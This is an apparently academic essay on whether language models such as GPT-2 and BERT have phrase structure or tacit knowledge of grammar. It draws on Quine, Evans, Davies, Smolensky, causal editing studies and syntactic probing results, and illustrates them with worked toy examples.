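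This is true, but it doesn't make the attribution incoherent, since a concept can apply to things other than those it was first used to describe. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz compare what language models reveal about the mind with what aeroplanes reveal about how birds fly, to warn against drawing conclusions about people from machines. But people used the word "wing" for birds first, and they apply it correctly to aeroplanes because an aeroplane's wings also generate lift.

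Futrell and Mahowald point out that all modern programming languages rest on formal linguistic theory, often with explicit context-free grammars and parsers. A compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, typically first groups `2 + 3 * 4` as `2 + (3 * 4)`. It is not a category mistake to say that such a compiler uses a phrase structure grammar. Programmers put that grammar into the compiler and can point to it. Whether a language model also uses one is a question of fact, and answering it requires looking for the grammar in the model.

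Capone and Lenci do not think the attribution is impossible, and they would like linguists to test their theories on language models. But they also think that language models don't really pair forms with meanings, which is what a grammar is meant to explain. Aeroplanes, by contrast, could teach engineers about aerodynamics because they really fly. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues go further, writing that the human mind builds hierarchical structures that determine meaning, whereas language models are probabilistic systems that analyse "flattened" strings of words and form no such structures.

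If phrase structure must by definition determine meaning, a tree that only affected the choice between "are" and "is" would not count as phrase structure. That definition is legitimate but stricter than most claims about models require. Bolhuis and colleagues base their claim that models form no such structures largely on the models' probabilistic nature and training. This argument comes close to the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against.

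### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

In a paper of 1970, W. V. Quine raised a difficulty about grammars in people that applies equally to networks. Behaviour *fits* a rule if the rule describes it correctly, as the motion of a falling stone fits the law of gravity. A rule *guides* behaviour, in Quine's sense, only if the person knows the rule and can state it. Chomsky's speakers are somewhere in between, because they supposedly follow rules that they cannot state. Quine asked how anyone could tell which rules these are, given that different grammars can be extensionally equivalent (Quine's term for weakly equivalent). Here are two:

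```
Grammar A          Grammar B          Shared by both
S  → NP VP         S → X PP           NP → the keys | the coins
VP → V PP          X → NP V           V  → are | were
                                      PP → on the table | in the box

A:  [the keys [are [on the table]]]
B:  [[the keys are] [on the table]]
```

Each grammar has two choices in each of three places, so each generates the same 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sentences. In grammar A "are on the table" is a phrase, and in grammar B "the keys are" is a phrase instead. A plain list of the eight sentences would also fit, without grouping any words into phrases. If someone accepts these eight sentences and rejects everything else, what would make it true that she has grammar A in her head? Quine insisted that any answer must connect with things that speakers are observably disposed to do, beyond accepting and rejecting strings, but he did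 not claim that there could be no answer.

Chomsky replied that Quine was asking more of linguists than of other scientists. Every theory has rivals that fit the existing data, and physicists do not conclude from this that there is no fact about which one is true. Linguists also have other kinds of evidence. For example, facts about Japanese can bear on the grammar of an English speaker, because any child could have learned either language, so the same inborn capacity must be able to acquire both grammars. Futrell and Mahowald describe a related part of Chomsky's 1965 theory, an evaluation procedure that ranks grammars which generate the same observed sentences. The ranking is meant to capture how people generalise to new sentences.

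This is a good answer for people, but only part of it carries over to networks. The argument from Japanese relies on an inborn capacity that all speakers share and transformers lack. Children's errors and brain responses are also evidence about people. A linguist could therefore have excellent reasons to attribute grammar A to English speakers but none to attribute it to GPT-2. Attributing it to GPT-2 requires evidence from the network itself.

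Some of that evidence can be behavioural. The word-deletion puzzle in which people and ChatGPT removed constituents is the sort of test Quine allowed, because grammars A and B predict different deletions even though they generate the same sentences. Gareth Evans and Martin Davies later answered Quine by appealing to the speaker's causal organisation. Researchers can experiment on a network's causal organisation by inspecting and altering its activations, which is much harder to do with a brain.

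Quine's definition of guidance gives an odd result for current language models. These models can state the rule that a verb agrees with the head of its subject, which many speakers cannot do. But stating a rule, like drawing a syntax tree on request, doesn't show that the rule produces the behaviour.

Kodner and colleagues raise a practical version of the same problem. To conclude from a minimal-pair test that a model encodes a grammar, a researcher has to assume that the model's outputs reflect human acceptability judgments well and that shallow cues do not explain its score.

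### Units that do not line up

In 2005 David Poeppel and David Embick described a mismatch between linguistics and neuroscience. Linguists work with units such as the syllable, the noun phrase and the clause, and with operations such as combining two phrases. Neuroscientists work with neurons, cortical columns and populations of cells, and with operations such as synchronised firing. Linguists also draw much finer distinctions than most studies of the brain do. The more serious problem is that the two sets of units seem incommensurable, because nobody knows how to match a noun phrase with anything neuroscientists work with.

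In a neural network, the difference in level of detail hardly matters, since anyone with access to the model can read every number in it. But the units of linguistics still don't match those of the network, because no part of a transformer is obviously a noun phrase or a rule. A single number in an activation may contribute to many features, each of which may be spread over many numbers.

Futrell and Mahowald think that messy and varied processes probably produce a model's subject-verb agreement, and that these processes may correspond only roughly to a category such as "grammatical subject". But they regard linguistic structure as a real pattern, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a high-level description that makes prediction much simpler. In Dennett's example, aliens can predict human movements perfectly from atomic physics but have no concept of belief or desire. They can calculate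 that a cluster of atoms will move towards the coffee shop, but miss what this has in common with every other case of someone wanting coffee. An account of the network that never mentioned subjects would similarly miss what "The keys to the cabinet are" has in common with thousands of other sentences.

The idea of a real pattern gives the attribution a clear but fairly undemanding sense. For Futrell and Mahowald, researchers can call the structure real without first finding a mechanism, and the mechanisms may turn out to be irreducibly complex. Their account is therefore compatible with a network that never computes anything corresponding to a phrase. A researcher who wants to know whether a particular network builds phrases still has to examine what it computes.

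The mismatch is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. A word processor has paragraphs even though no transistor in the computer is a paragraph, and this doesn't puzzle us because programmers can describe the levels in between. Poeppel and Embick drew a similar lesson for the brain. They proposed breaking linguistic operations down into simpler computations that neural circuits might perform, rather than concluding that grammar has no place there. The same work remains to be done for neural networks. Until someone does it, the mismatch is a reason to be less confident that networks have phrase structure, but not enough to conclude that they lack it.

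If the argument ruled out phrase structure in networks, it would also rule it out in brains, since Poeppel and Embick were writing about brains. Most critics would not want that result, but Ben Ambridge accepts something like it. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Ambridge calls language models an existence proof that a learner can acquire grammar without starting from abstract rules and categories, or even building them "except in the most distributed, emergent sense". Ambridge thinks children may learn the same way. The view is consistent, but Ambridge concedes a good deal by allowing that exception, because a noun phrase spread over many activations would still be a noun phrase if it played the right role.

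### The approximator argument

Some critics compare neural networks to Ptolemy's epicycles because both can fit almost anything. They are right that success is evidence for a particular structure only if a system without that structure would probably have failed. But they overlook the soft inductive biases that make a network more likely to learn some functions than others.

Futrell and Mahowald give the example of parity, the function that returns "odd" or "even" depending on the number of ones in a string of ones and zeros. A transformer can represent parity, but only with weights so delicately balanced that a small change gives a different function, so training is unlikely to produce them. Kodner and colleagues are sceptical about language models as theories of language, but they also reject the idea that the networks are blank slates. They cite a 2020 experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni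 in which a few training examples fitted both a hierarchical rule and a rule based on linear order. Transformers apparently learned the hierarchical rule, while convolutional networks (a design best known from image recognition) learned the linear one, a difference that flexibility alone cannot explain.

Critics also point to "impossible" languages, whose rules are unlike those of any human language. If a model learns these as easily as English, a preference for phrases explains little of its success with English. The evidence is disputed. Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained networks with GPT-2's design on English and on scrambled versions of it, including one that places an agreement marker exactly four tokens from the verb. Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on that study, report that the networks learned real English consistently faster.

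Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell argue in their commentary that this overstates the result. The hardest of the artificial languages consisted of randomly shuffled words, so it had no word order to learn. Another used a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length, so learning it amounts to learning many languages at once. The networks learned several of the others almost as easily as English, and later studies found that models learn partly or fully reversed text about as well as normal text.

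Bowers and Mitchell are right that the hardest cases prove little, and the reversed languages are a problem for the claim that networks learn as people do. But the evidence about people is also limited. Futrell and Mahowald describe one of the most relevant studies, which involved four linguistics students and one man with an exceptional gift for languages. The man seems to have learned two of the three kinds of impossible rule. More importantly, a network's ability to learn a counting rule from one text does not show that it uses one for another. A network that can learn impossible rules could still learn phrases from English.

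Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, take a more favourable view of epicycles. The best Earth-centred models put the wrong body at the centre, but they captured real regularities and predicted the positions of the planets to several significant figures, including positions that nobody had yet observed. Ladyman and Nefdt conclude that a scientific model can represent what is possible in some domain without representing the mechanism behind it, and that language models can do this for language. On this view, a network could be an excellent model of English even if no part of it corresponded to a phrase.

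The approximator argument is therefore a good reason not to infer phrase structure from a network's success alone, but no reason to think that a particular network lacks it.

### Testing the charge of falsity

Evidence that the claim is false has to come from particular models, and there is some. Bjarki Ármannsson and colleagues report on gender agreement in Icelandic in another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald. In sentences roughly like "She is a good doctor", the adjective should take the gender of "doctor", the noun in its own phrase. Native speakers accepted 99% of the grammatical sentences and 0.3% of the ungrammatical ones. The most accurate model was right 57% of the time, and almost all the others did worse than chance, often because they matched the adjective to the subject. These were the leading models of 2024, and they had presumably seen far more Icelandic than a child does.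 The result is good evidence that their agreement did not follow the phrase boundary in this construction, but it is weak evidence about newer models or about the same models in English.

Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, tested better-known constructions and drew an unusual conclusion from the models' success. GPT-4, Llama 3 and other models rated sentences from 80 sets in English and Norwegian on a scale from 1 to 5. Some sets tested yes/no questions. English speakers turn "The boy who is crying will go outside" into "Will the boy who is crying go outside?", moving the main clause's verb rather than the first verb in the string. GPT-4's ratings matched the expected judgments on all the English items of this type. On questions such as "Which book did John read and Mary review?", where one phrase has to fill a gap in both halves, its ratings matched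 83% of the time in English and 29% in Norwegian.

Johnsen takes the results to show sensitivity to syntax "without explicit encoding", and warns against treating structure as something inside the model. On this view, the structure latent in the training data explains the models' behaviour. This is close to Harris's account of grammar as a description of a corpus. But Johnsen also concludes in the same article that models "encode abstract syntactic structure", which is hard to reconcile with the first statement.

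The ratings can't distinguish between them, because Johnsen deliberately studied only sentences and judgments, not the models' activations. Even the evidence for sensitivity has a flaw. Moving the wrong verb in the example would give "Is the boy who crying will go outside?", but Johnsen's illustrative ungrammatical sentence is "Had the boy who is crying will go outside?", which a model could reject simply because "had" does not go with "will go". Better sentences would fix this.

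## The view that causal organisation decides

In reply to Quine, the philosopher Gareth Evans argued in 1981 that the causes of a speaker's responses determine which of several equivalent grammars she has. On this view, a system has a grammar if its causal organisation mirrors that of the grammar, even if nobody wrote the rules into it and it cannot state them. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. A network could therefore have phrase structure without containing anything that looks like a tree, and could lack it even if its outputs were perfect.

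### A language with a hundred sentences

Evans wrote about theories of meaning, but his argument works for grammars too. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, describes his example, a language with ten names (a, b, c...) and ten predicates (F, G, H...). Every sentence is a predicate followed by a name, so there are 10 × 10 = 100 sentences. Here are two theories that give each sentence the same meaning:

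```
List theory (100 clauses)
  "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.
  "Fb" is true if and only if Harry is bald.
  "Ga" is true if and only if John is happy.
  ... and 97 more

Word theory (21 clauses)
  10 for names:        "a" stands for John, "b" for Harry ...
  10 for predicates:   "F" applies to bald things, "G" to happy things ...
   1 for combination:  a predicate followed by a name is true if and only if
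                       the predicate applies to what the name stands for.
```

Anyone who understands all 100 sentences fits both theories. Evans proposed reading the theories as claims about states inside the speaker. On the list theory, she has 100 separate states, one for each sentence, while on the word theory she has 20, one for each word. The states for "F" and "a" together cause her response to "Fa", and the state for "a" also helps to cause her responses to nine other sentences.

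These two speakers would learn and forget differently. Ten well-chosen sentences (Fa, Gb, Hc and so on) contain all twenty words. A speaker with a state for each word could learn those ten and then understand the other ninety, while a speaker with a state for each sentence would have to learn each of those separately. If an illness destroyed the state for "a", the first speaker would lose ten sentences at once. If it destroyed the state for "F" as well, she would lose 19 in total, because "Fa" contains both words. The second speaker's losses would not follow this pattern.

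Evans thought that a good account of the speaker's brain would settle the matter. Wright replies that evidence about how speakers learn and lose linguistic abilities would determine which account of the brain we accepted. Researchers can cause such losses deliberately in an artificial network.

Evans did not think that these states were beliefs. As Wright explains, a rat that avoids a poisonous food has only a disposition to avoid it. A person who believes that the food is poisonous can also warn her family, or feed it to an enemy. Tacit knowledge of a grammar is more like the rat's disposition, because the speaker uses it only to speak and understand. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, concludes that tacit knowledge is not knowledge. Even if that is right, we can still ask whether a network has the organisation Evans described, without calling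 it knowledge.

### The missing state

The word theory has 21 clauses, but Evans attributed only 20 states to the speaker. Wright noticed that the clause for combination has no corresponding state. Evans defined the state for "a" as one that makes a speaker respond correctly to "Fa" if she also has the state for "F". A speaker with all 20 states therefore already combines words correctly, so a state for the combination clause would add nothing.

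This gap matters especially for phrase structure, because a rule such as S → NP VP is a rule of combination. If Evans's test finds states for words but not for rules, passing it shows only that a system has a vocabulary it can recombine, not that it has a grammar.

The philosopher Martin Davies tried to close the gap. He considered a further theory with only 20 clauses, which builds the combination into each of the ten predicates. For example, "F" followed by a name is true if and only if the thing named is bald. According to the blog post, he proposed telling this theory apart from the 21-clause one by how speakers revise what they know. Suppose the community starts to put the name before the predicate. A speaker with a single state for combination could adjust to the new order in all 100 sentences by changing that state. A speaker with a separate instruction for each predicate would have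 to change all ten instructions.

A similar test for a language model could target the rule NP → Det Nominal. Researchers could train the model a little further on text that uses only some nouns and puts "the" after them ("keys the"), then check whether the model also puts "the" after other nouns. If it did, that would be some evidence for a single rule. But training changes many weights at once, so the model might have formed the general rule during the new training rather than having it beforehand.

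Davies also showed that patterns of loss can mislead. In his example, a speaker has memorised all 100 sentences separately and stores them in a 10 × 10 grid of memory cells, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. Each cell needs two nutrients, one supplied along its row and one along its column. If the supply to the row for "a" fails, she loses exactly the ten sentences that contain "a", as if she had lost a word, although she has only a list of sentences. Davies attributed the problem to the nutrients, which keep the cells alive but have no connection with the information in them. According to the blog post, it is doubtful that his test of revision avoids this problem, since someone might invent an equally uninformative mechanism that produces the right pattern of revision.

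Experiments on networks can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that deleting a component ruins agreement in every sentence with "the keys to the cabinet". The component might represent the phrase, or it might just keep the activations in a range that later layers can use.

Wright also objected that someone could keep the list of 100 sentences and add that a single state contributes to every sentence containing "a". This would account for the learning and the loss without mentioning what "a" stands for. According to the blog post, Wright suggested that such evidence may show sensitivity to syntax only. That is a problem for a theory of meaning but much less of one for a grammar, which only has to describe the words, their groups and how the groups combine. It does mean that a state common to many sentences counts as a noun phrase only if it also combines with other states as a noun phrase does.

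### One state for a noun phrase

In 1990 Davies restated the test for neural networks. For a group of inputs and outputs that share a pattern, he asked whether there is "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" (quoted in Budding 2025, *What Do Large Language Models Know?*). If there is, he calls the process causally systematic with respect to that pattern. The ten sentences with "a" in Evans's language share a pattern, and the state for "a" would be their common factor.

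For phrase structure, one state should serve "the keys to the cabinet" wherever the phrase occurs. Here are three places where it might affect the next word:

```
The keys to the cabinet ___              are / is
She found the keys to the cabinet
   and hid ___                           them / it
Beside the keys to the cabinet ___       are / is
```

If the network has one state for the phrase, changing that state from plural to singular should shift probability from "are" to "is" in the first example and from "them" to "it" in the second. It should have little effect in the third ("Beside the keys to the cabinet is a note"), because the phrase is not the subject there. In a left-to-right transformer, the most natural place for this state is the position of "cabinet", the first with access to the whole phrase.

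However, a network could pass this test with a state for the word "keys" alone, since that word fixes the number of the phrase. A better example is "the key and the coin", which is plural even though both nouns are singular. If the same state causes "are" when this phrase is a subject and "them" when it is an object, it can't simply be a state for one of the nouns. The network might still have learned that "and" usually means plural. To rule this out, researchers could use a phrase like "the key to the cabinet and the drawer". It takes "is" if one key opens both and "are" if the drawer is a separate item, so the correct verb depends on how the words are grouped.

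If "the keys to the cabinet" passed every such test, we could say that the network has a state for this phrase. To say that it also has a rule such as NP → Det Nominal, we would need the states for all such phrases to have a common cause.

### Why Davies thought networks fail

Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge, which Budding explains with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". The first, *semantic description*, requires the inputs and outputs to represent something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do. The second, *causal systematicity*, requires one common factor for all the inputs about the Eiffel Tower and another for those about the Brandenburg Gate. The third, *syntactic structure*, requires all inputs of a given type to share some internal property that triggers the same processing. Davies uses "syntactic" in a sense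 unrelated to grammar, and the property could be a pattern of activation that is present whenever the input is about the Eiffel Tower.

He argued that networks of the kind current in 1990 fail this last condition. They spread the representation of a word over many units, and the pattern changes with the context. A network's pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from its pattern in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have no property in common, nothing guarantees that the network will process them in the same way, so there may be no common factor.

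This difficulty is especially serious for noun phrases, because a network has to build the state for a phrase from its words, and the result will probably vary with the rest of the context. But Davies's condition is very strict. A network that reliably extends what it has learned about "coffee" to new sentences would fail it if the patterns were merely similar, and would then count as no more systematic than a table that lists every sentence separately.

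### Budding's case for transformers

Budding accepts Davies's other two conditions but relaxes this one. In her version, inputs with similar meanings only need to be close together in the network's vector space, rather than share an identical property, so that the network can detect their similarity and process them in similar ways. She argues that transformers satisfy this condition because their embedding layer, which turns words into vectors, gives similar vectors to words with similar meanings.

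She may be conceding more than she has to about single words. The vector that a transformer first looks up for "coffee" is the same in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the strict condition holds at that stage. The patterns diverge in the later layers, and those layers would also have to build the phrases, because the embedding layer has no entry for "the keys to the cabinet". Budding's appeal to the embedding layer is therefore least helpful for phrase structure.

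Closeness isn't quite the right condition for grammar either, because two words can have similar vectors overall without sharing the features that the network uses to choose the verb. "Key" and "keys" have very similar meanings, so their vectors are probably close, but they need different verb forms. "Keys" and "senators" need the same form, although they have little in common except that both are plural nouns.

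Budding's evidence for causal systematicity comes from a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues of GPT-J, an early open language model. They gave the model prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and corrupted its activations until it no longer predicted "Paris". They then restored the activations piece by piece to find which ones brought back the right answer. Feedforward steps in the middle layers were important. Next, they changed the weights of one such step at the last token of the subject ("Tower") to make the model associate the Eiffel Tower with Rome. The edited model usually gave the new location for paraphrased prompts too, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. Budding concludes that the feedforward step acts as a causal common factor, and calls the evidence compelling but preliminary.

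She also gives reasons for caution. The edits sometimes failed to carry over to paraphrases, and sometimes changed other facts. More worryingly, Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing other layers worked about as well as editing the ones Meng's method picked out. An edit writes something new into the network, and if it works in many layers, its success in one is weak evidence that the original fact was stored there.

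Even if we accept the evidence, it does not bear on composition. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" corresponds to a whole sentence in Evans's language, with a name and a predicate. Meng and colleagues changed this one fact in the network, and the change carried over to other wordings. That is evidence against a network that stores every wording separately, but we would also expect it under the list theory if each clause in the list covers several wordings. To support the word theory, researchers would need to find a state for the Eiffel Tower that combines with separate states for being in a place, being tall or being made of iron.

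Budding says she is concerned with facts and meanings, and for grammar she refers to earlier reviews that report fairly robust evidence. So her article shows that a transformer could have tacit knowledge in roughly Davies's sense, but showing that it has tacit knowledge of phrase structure would take different experiments. The edit at "Tower" gives only a small hint of this, by suggesting that the network gathers information about a multi-word name at its last word. But a familiar name may work like a single long word, whereas a network has to put together "the keys to the cabinet" because few texts contain it.

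### Rules as approximations

Davies and Budding disagree about how closely a network must match the theory we attribute to it. Wright had already suggested a looser match. We might explain how pigeons find their way home by writing a program that would guide a machine in the same way, then studying how the bird embodies it. Wright saw no reason for each clause of the program to correspond to exactly one brain state. But he admitted that somebody still had to explain what it means for a system to embody information. More recent work on causal abstraction also bears on this question.

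In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed that symbolic rules describe a network approximately, much as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. Newton's laws predict the path of a thrown ball very well, although quantum mechanics describes its particles more accurately. Similarly, a network's exact laws are the equations that determine its activations, and a rule such as S → NP VP could describe their overall effect to a good approximation.

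Smolensky illustrated this with a small network that answered questions about an electrical circuit. It had many weak constraints between small features of the circuit, each of which could be overridden by the other constraints. If the network received a consistent question and had enough time to settle, its answers perfectly obeyed Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance. If it had too little time or the question was inconsistent, it gave an answer that satisfied as many constraints as it could. Ohm's law therefore described what the network did under ideal conditions, although no part of the network contained the law.

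This gives a fairly natural reading of competence in a network. A language model may choose "are" correctly in ordinary sentences but fail when several attractors come before the verb. On Smolensky's view, the agreement rule describes the ideal case, and the errors come from the underlying process that the rule approximates. But the analogy with physics sets a high standard, because physicists can derive the approximate success of Newton's laws from quantum mechanics and calculate where those laws break down. Nobody can yet do the same for the English agreement rule from the weights of a large language model.

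### How a vector can hold a phrase

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thought requires representations with parts that combine, since anyone who can think that John loves the girl, for example, can also think that the girl loves John. They held that classical, symbol-based systems are committed to such representations and that connectionist neural networks are not. Smolensky responded with *tensor product representations*, a way to encode structured information in a vector.

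The method gives each word a vector and each position in the structure (a *role*) another. It multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector, and then adds up the results for the whole phrase. Here is a small example for "keys to the cabinet", leaving out the small words:

```
keys = (2, 1)       cabinet  = (1,  3)
head = (1, 1)       modifier = (1, -1)

keys × head     cabinet × modifier     phrase
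  2   2              1  -1              3   1
  1   1       +      3  -3       =      4  -2
```

The four numbers on the right represent the phrase. If "cabinet" were the head and "keys" the modifier, the numbers would be 3, −1, 4 and 2. Simply adding the two word vectors would give (3, 4) in both cases, so the sum would not show which word is the head.

To find the head, multiply each row by the head's vector, add up and divide by two:

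```
(3×1 + 1×1) / 2 = 2
(4×1 − 2×1) / 2 = 1        result: (2, 1) = keys
```

A neural network can easily do this calculation, because it is a weighted sum. The same weights find the head of any phrase represented this way. If we replace "cabinet" with "box", whose vector is (0, 2), the four numbers become 2, 2, 3 and −1, but the calculation still returns (2, 1).

This is a good answer to Davies's argument about "coffee". The complete pattern changes with the context, but "keys" as head contributes the same four numbers every time, so variation in the patterns doesn't show that they have nothing in common. Someone who agrees with Fodor and Pylyshyn might object that the phrase's four numbers contain neither "keys" nor "cabinet" as a separate part. On the causal view, this matters less than what later layers do with the numbers. If they extract the head and use it to choose the verb, and do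 so for noun phrases in general, then the head is a common factor in Davies's sense. If they never extract it, the structure can be decoded but has no causal use.

Trees can also nest, because a phrase can take the place of a word, but each level of nesting doubles the length of the vector. In this example a word has two numbers and a phrase has four, so a phrase that contains another phrase would need eight, and the next level sixteen. A transformer's vectors have a fixed length, so with enough nesting the roles would have to overlap.

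Suppose the modifier's vector is (1, −0.8) instead of (1, −1), so that it overlaps slightly with the head's. The calculation for the head then returns (2.1, 1.3), which is still much closer to "keys" than to "cabinet" but includes a tenth of the vector for "cabinet". In a deeper tree with more overlapping roles, such traces would add up and the network would sometimes pick the wrong noun. The network would then have an approximate phrase structure, in the sense that its errors would depend more on the nouns' roles in the tree than on the number of words between them and the verb. Smolensky's construction proves that a network can represent trees in this way, but not that any given language model does.

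### Whether approximate truth is enough

Requiring exact truth would be unreasonable, since hardly any scientific model is exactly true. Ladyman and Nefdt give the example of Mercury's orbit, which Newton's theory predicts well but not perfectly. Newtonian physics also explains why the Moon always shows us the same side, and physicists still accept that explanation although general relativity has replaced Newton's theory. Likewise, a grammar doesn't have to fit a network perfectly to explain why the network writes "are".

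But a theory can be approximately true of a system's behaviour without describing what causes it. As Ladyman and Nefdt point out, Kepler's laws describe how the planets move but don't mention forces, while Newton's theory also gives a cause. Similarly, a grammar that closely approximated only a network's outputs would show conformity but not tacit knowledge, however small the errors. Tacit knowledge requires the grammar to approximate the network's causal organisation, so that it predicts reasonably well what happens when someone changes the state for a phrase.

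Allowing approximation also makes Quine's problem harder. Two grammars that group the same words differently may both be roughly true of a network, and so may cruder descriptions such as "agree with the first noun". To choose between them, we would have to compare how well each predicts the effects of interventions and the network's mistakes. If the network chose the wrong verb form when phrases were nested more deeply, even in sentences of the same length, a description based on phrases would explain the errors better than one that only counts words.

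## Whether a tree decoded from activations belongs to the model

If a grammar describes a network's causal organisation, the network must have states that carry the structure of the sentence it is processing. Researchers look for these states with probes. Of the 147 probing studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, 85% report recovering syntactic information, although researchers may be less likely to publish failures. But a probe's success depends on the network, the sentence and the probe's own training. Before we attribute a decoded tree to the network, we need to know how much each contributed.

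### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole dependency trees. They used the distance that a tree defines between any two words, which is the number of links on the path between them. In the UD tree for "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "keys" and "cabinet" are one link apart. "Keys" and "are" are two apart, because the path goes through "table", and "cabinet" and "are" are three apart. Two words are linked exactly when their distance is one, so the distances determine the tree except for the direction of its links.

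The probe calculates a distance from the activations h_i and h_j of two words:

```
probe distance(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²
```

B is a matrix, which turns each activation into a new vector by taking weighted sums of its numbers, and ‖...‖² is the sum of the squares of the resulting numbers. The matrix is needed because activations carry a lot of information besides syntax. Training adjusts B but leaves the network unchanged. For each annotated sentence of n words, it tries to reduce this quantity:

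```
1/n² · sum over all pairs (i, j) of | tree distance(i, j) − probe distance(i, j) |
```

To get a tree for a new sentence, Hewitt and Manning compute the probe distance between each pair of words and take the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance.

Here is an example with four words and made-up activations of three numbers each. The third number is 3 for furniture and 0 for everything else, and B simply drops it:

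```
           activation       after B
keys       (0,  0, 0)       (0,  0)
cabinet    (0,  1, 3)       (0,  1)
table      (1,  0, 3)       (1,  0)
are        (1, -1, 0)       (1, -1)

squared distance    before B    after B    UD tree
keys – cabinet         10          1          1
keys – table           10          1          1
table – are            10          1          1
keys – are              2          2          2
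cabinet – table         2          2          2
cabinet – are          14          5          3
```

Before B is applied, "cabinet" and "table" are close together because both are furniture, and the minimum spanning tree has only one of the three correct links. After B is applied, the three shortest distances are between the three pairs of words linked in the UD tree. The distance between "cabinet" and "are" is still wrong (5 instead of 3), but this doesn't affect the minimum spanning tree.

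Hewitt and Manning trained their probe on the Penn Treebank, converted to Stanford Dependencies, a different annotation standard from UD. They tested BERT and ELMo, an older recurrent network, and counted how many of the treebank's links the probe recovered:

| What the tree is based on | Links recovered |
|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next, without a probe | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% |
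| The same vectors after a layer with random weights | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The vectors that B produced needed no more than 64 to 128 numbers, although BERT-large's activations have 1,024. A second probe predicted how deep each word is in the tree. Depth gives the direction of each link, because the deeper of the two linked words depends on the other. For BERT-large, this probe correctly identified the root of 90% of sentences.

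The trained networks matched the treebank much better than the baselines did. This comparison matters because any set of distances has a minimum spanning tree and CKY returns a tree for any set of deletions, so both methods would produce a tree whatever the network had learned.

Hewitt and Manning suggest that tree distance could explain agreement, because the verb is closer to its subject than to any attractor. This holds in the UD tree above, where the path from "are" to "cabinet" passes through "keys". *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's informal account of the work, gives examples in which the subject and verb stay close in the trees decoded from BERT as attractors are added, despite mistakes elsewhere in the trees. They also stay close when the verb has the wrong number, so the probe is probably not just pairing the verb with a noun of the same number.

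### Decoding constituents

A perfect dependency probe would still miss many phrases. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps et al., 2022) compared dependency and constituency trees for the Penn Treebank and found that 97% of the word groups in the dependency trees are also constituents, but only 54% of the constituents appear in the dependency trees.

They therefore decoded constituents directly. For each pair of neighbouring words, their probes predict the label of the smallest phrase that contains both, and how much deeper or higher in the tree this phrase is than the one for the previous pair. With the brackets used for the running example at the start, the correct answers are:

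```
pair             smallest phrase     change in depth
The keys         NP                  (starts one level below S)
keys to          NP                   0
to the           PP                  +1
the cabinet      NP                  +1
cabinet are      S                   -3
are on           VP                  +1
on the           PP                  +1
the table        NP                  +1
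```

The whole tree can be rebuilt from this list. The drop of three levels at "cabinet are", for example, marks the end of the subject and of the two phrases inside it. A third probe handles single-word phrases. All three probes are linear, meaning they only compute weighted sums of the activations and pick the label with the highest score.

Arps and colleagues compared the probes' constituents with the treebank's using F1, a score that combines the share of predicted constituents that are correct with the share of the treebank's constituents that the probes found. Probes on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, scored 82.6, while probes on a network with BERT's design and random weights scored 51.4.

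They also tested whether the probes depended on the sentences' meaning by replacing up to two thirds of the words with others that occur in the same grammatical context. For instance, "the Dutch publishing group" became "a Dutch snaking group". When they trained and tested the probes on this text, RoBERTa's score fell to 72.8, but the random network's score also fell, so RoBERTa's lead shrank only from 31 points to 28.

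Another of their results suggests that the trees do not come from the probes alone. When they decoded trees from RoBERTa twice, the two sets agreed almost completely, with an F1 of 96.3. Trees from different models varied much more, and a sentence that was parsed well using RoBERTa was not reliably parsed well using XLNet, a model of the same size (the correlation was 0.52). If the trees came from the probes alone, we would expect the choice of model to matter less.

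### Control tasks

A powerful enough probe could learn to parse from any vectors that identify the words and their order. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Its control tasks give every word a random label that stays the same in all sentences. In the part-of-speech task, "keys" might always count as an adverb. In the dependency task, each word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A language model can't have learned these random rules from its training text, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

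They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo. For links, the simpler probe was bilinear, which means that it scores a pair of words by multiplying their activations together with learned weights:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control | Links | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 89.0% | 82.4% |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 92.3% | 93.0% |

For parts of speech, the two probes are about equally accurate, but the neural network is much better at memorising random labels. For links, the neural network learns the random rules slightly better than the real ones, so its extra accuracy over the bilinear probe is poor evidence about ELMo.

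However, a probe that can memorise one rule for each word can't necessarily parse. The correct link for "keys" varies from sentence to sentence, so memorising facts about the word would not be enough to find it. The structural probe's poor result on ELMo's word vectors without context is more relevant, because it shows that this probe can't build trees from word identities alone.

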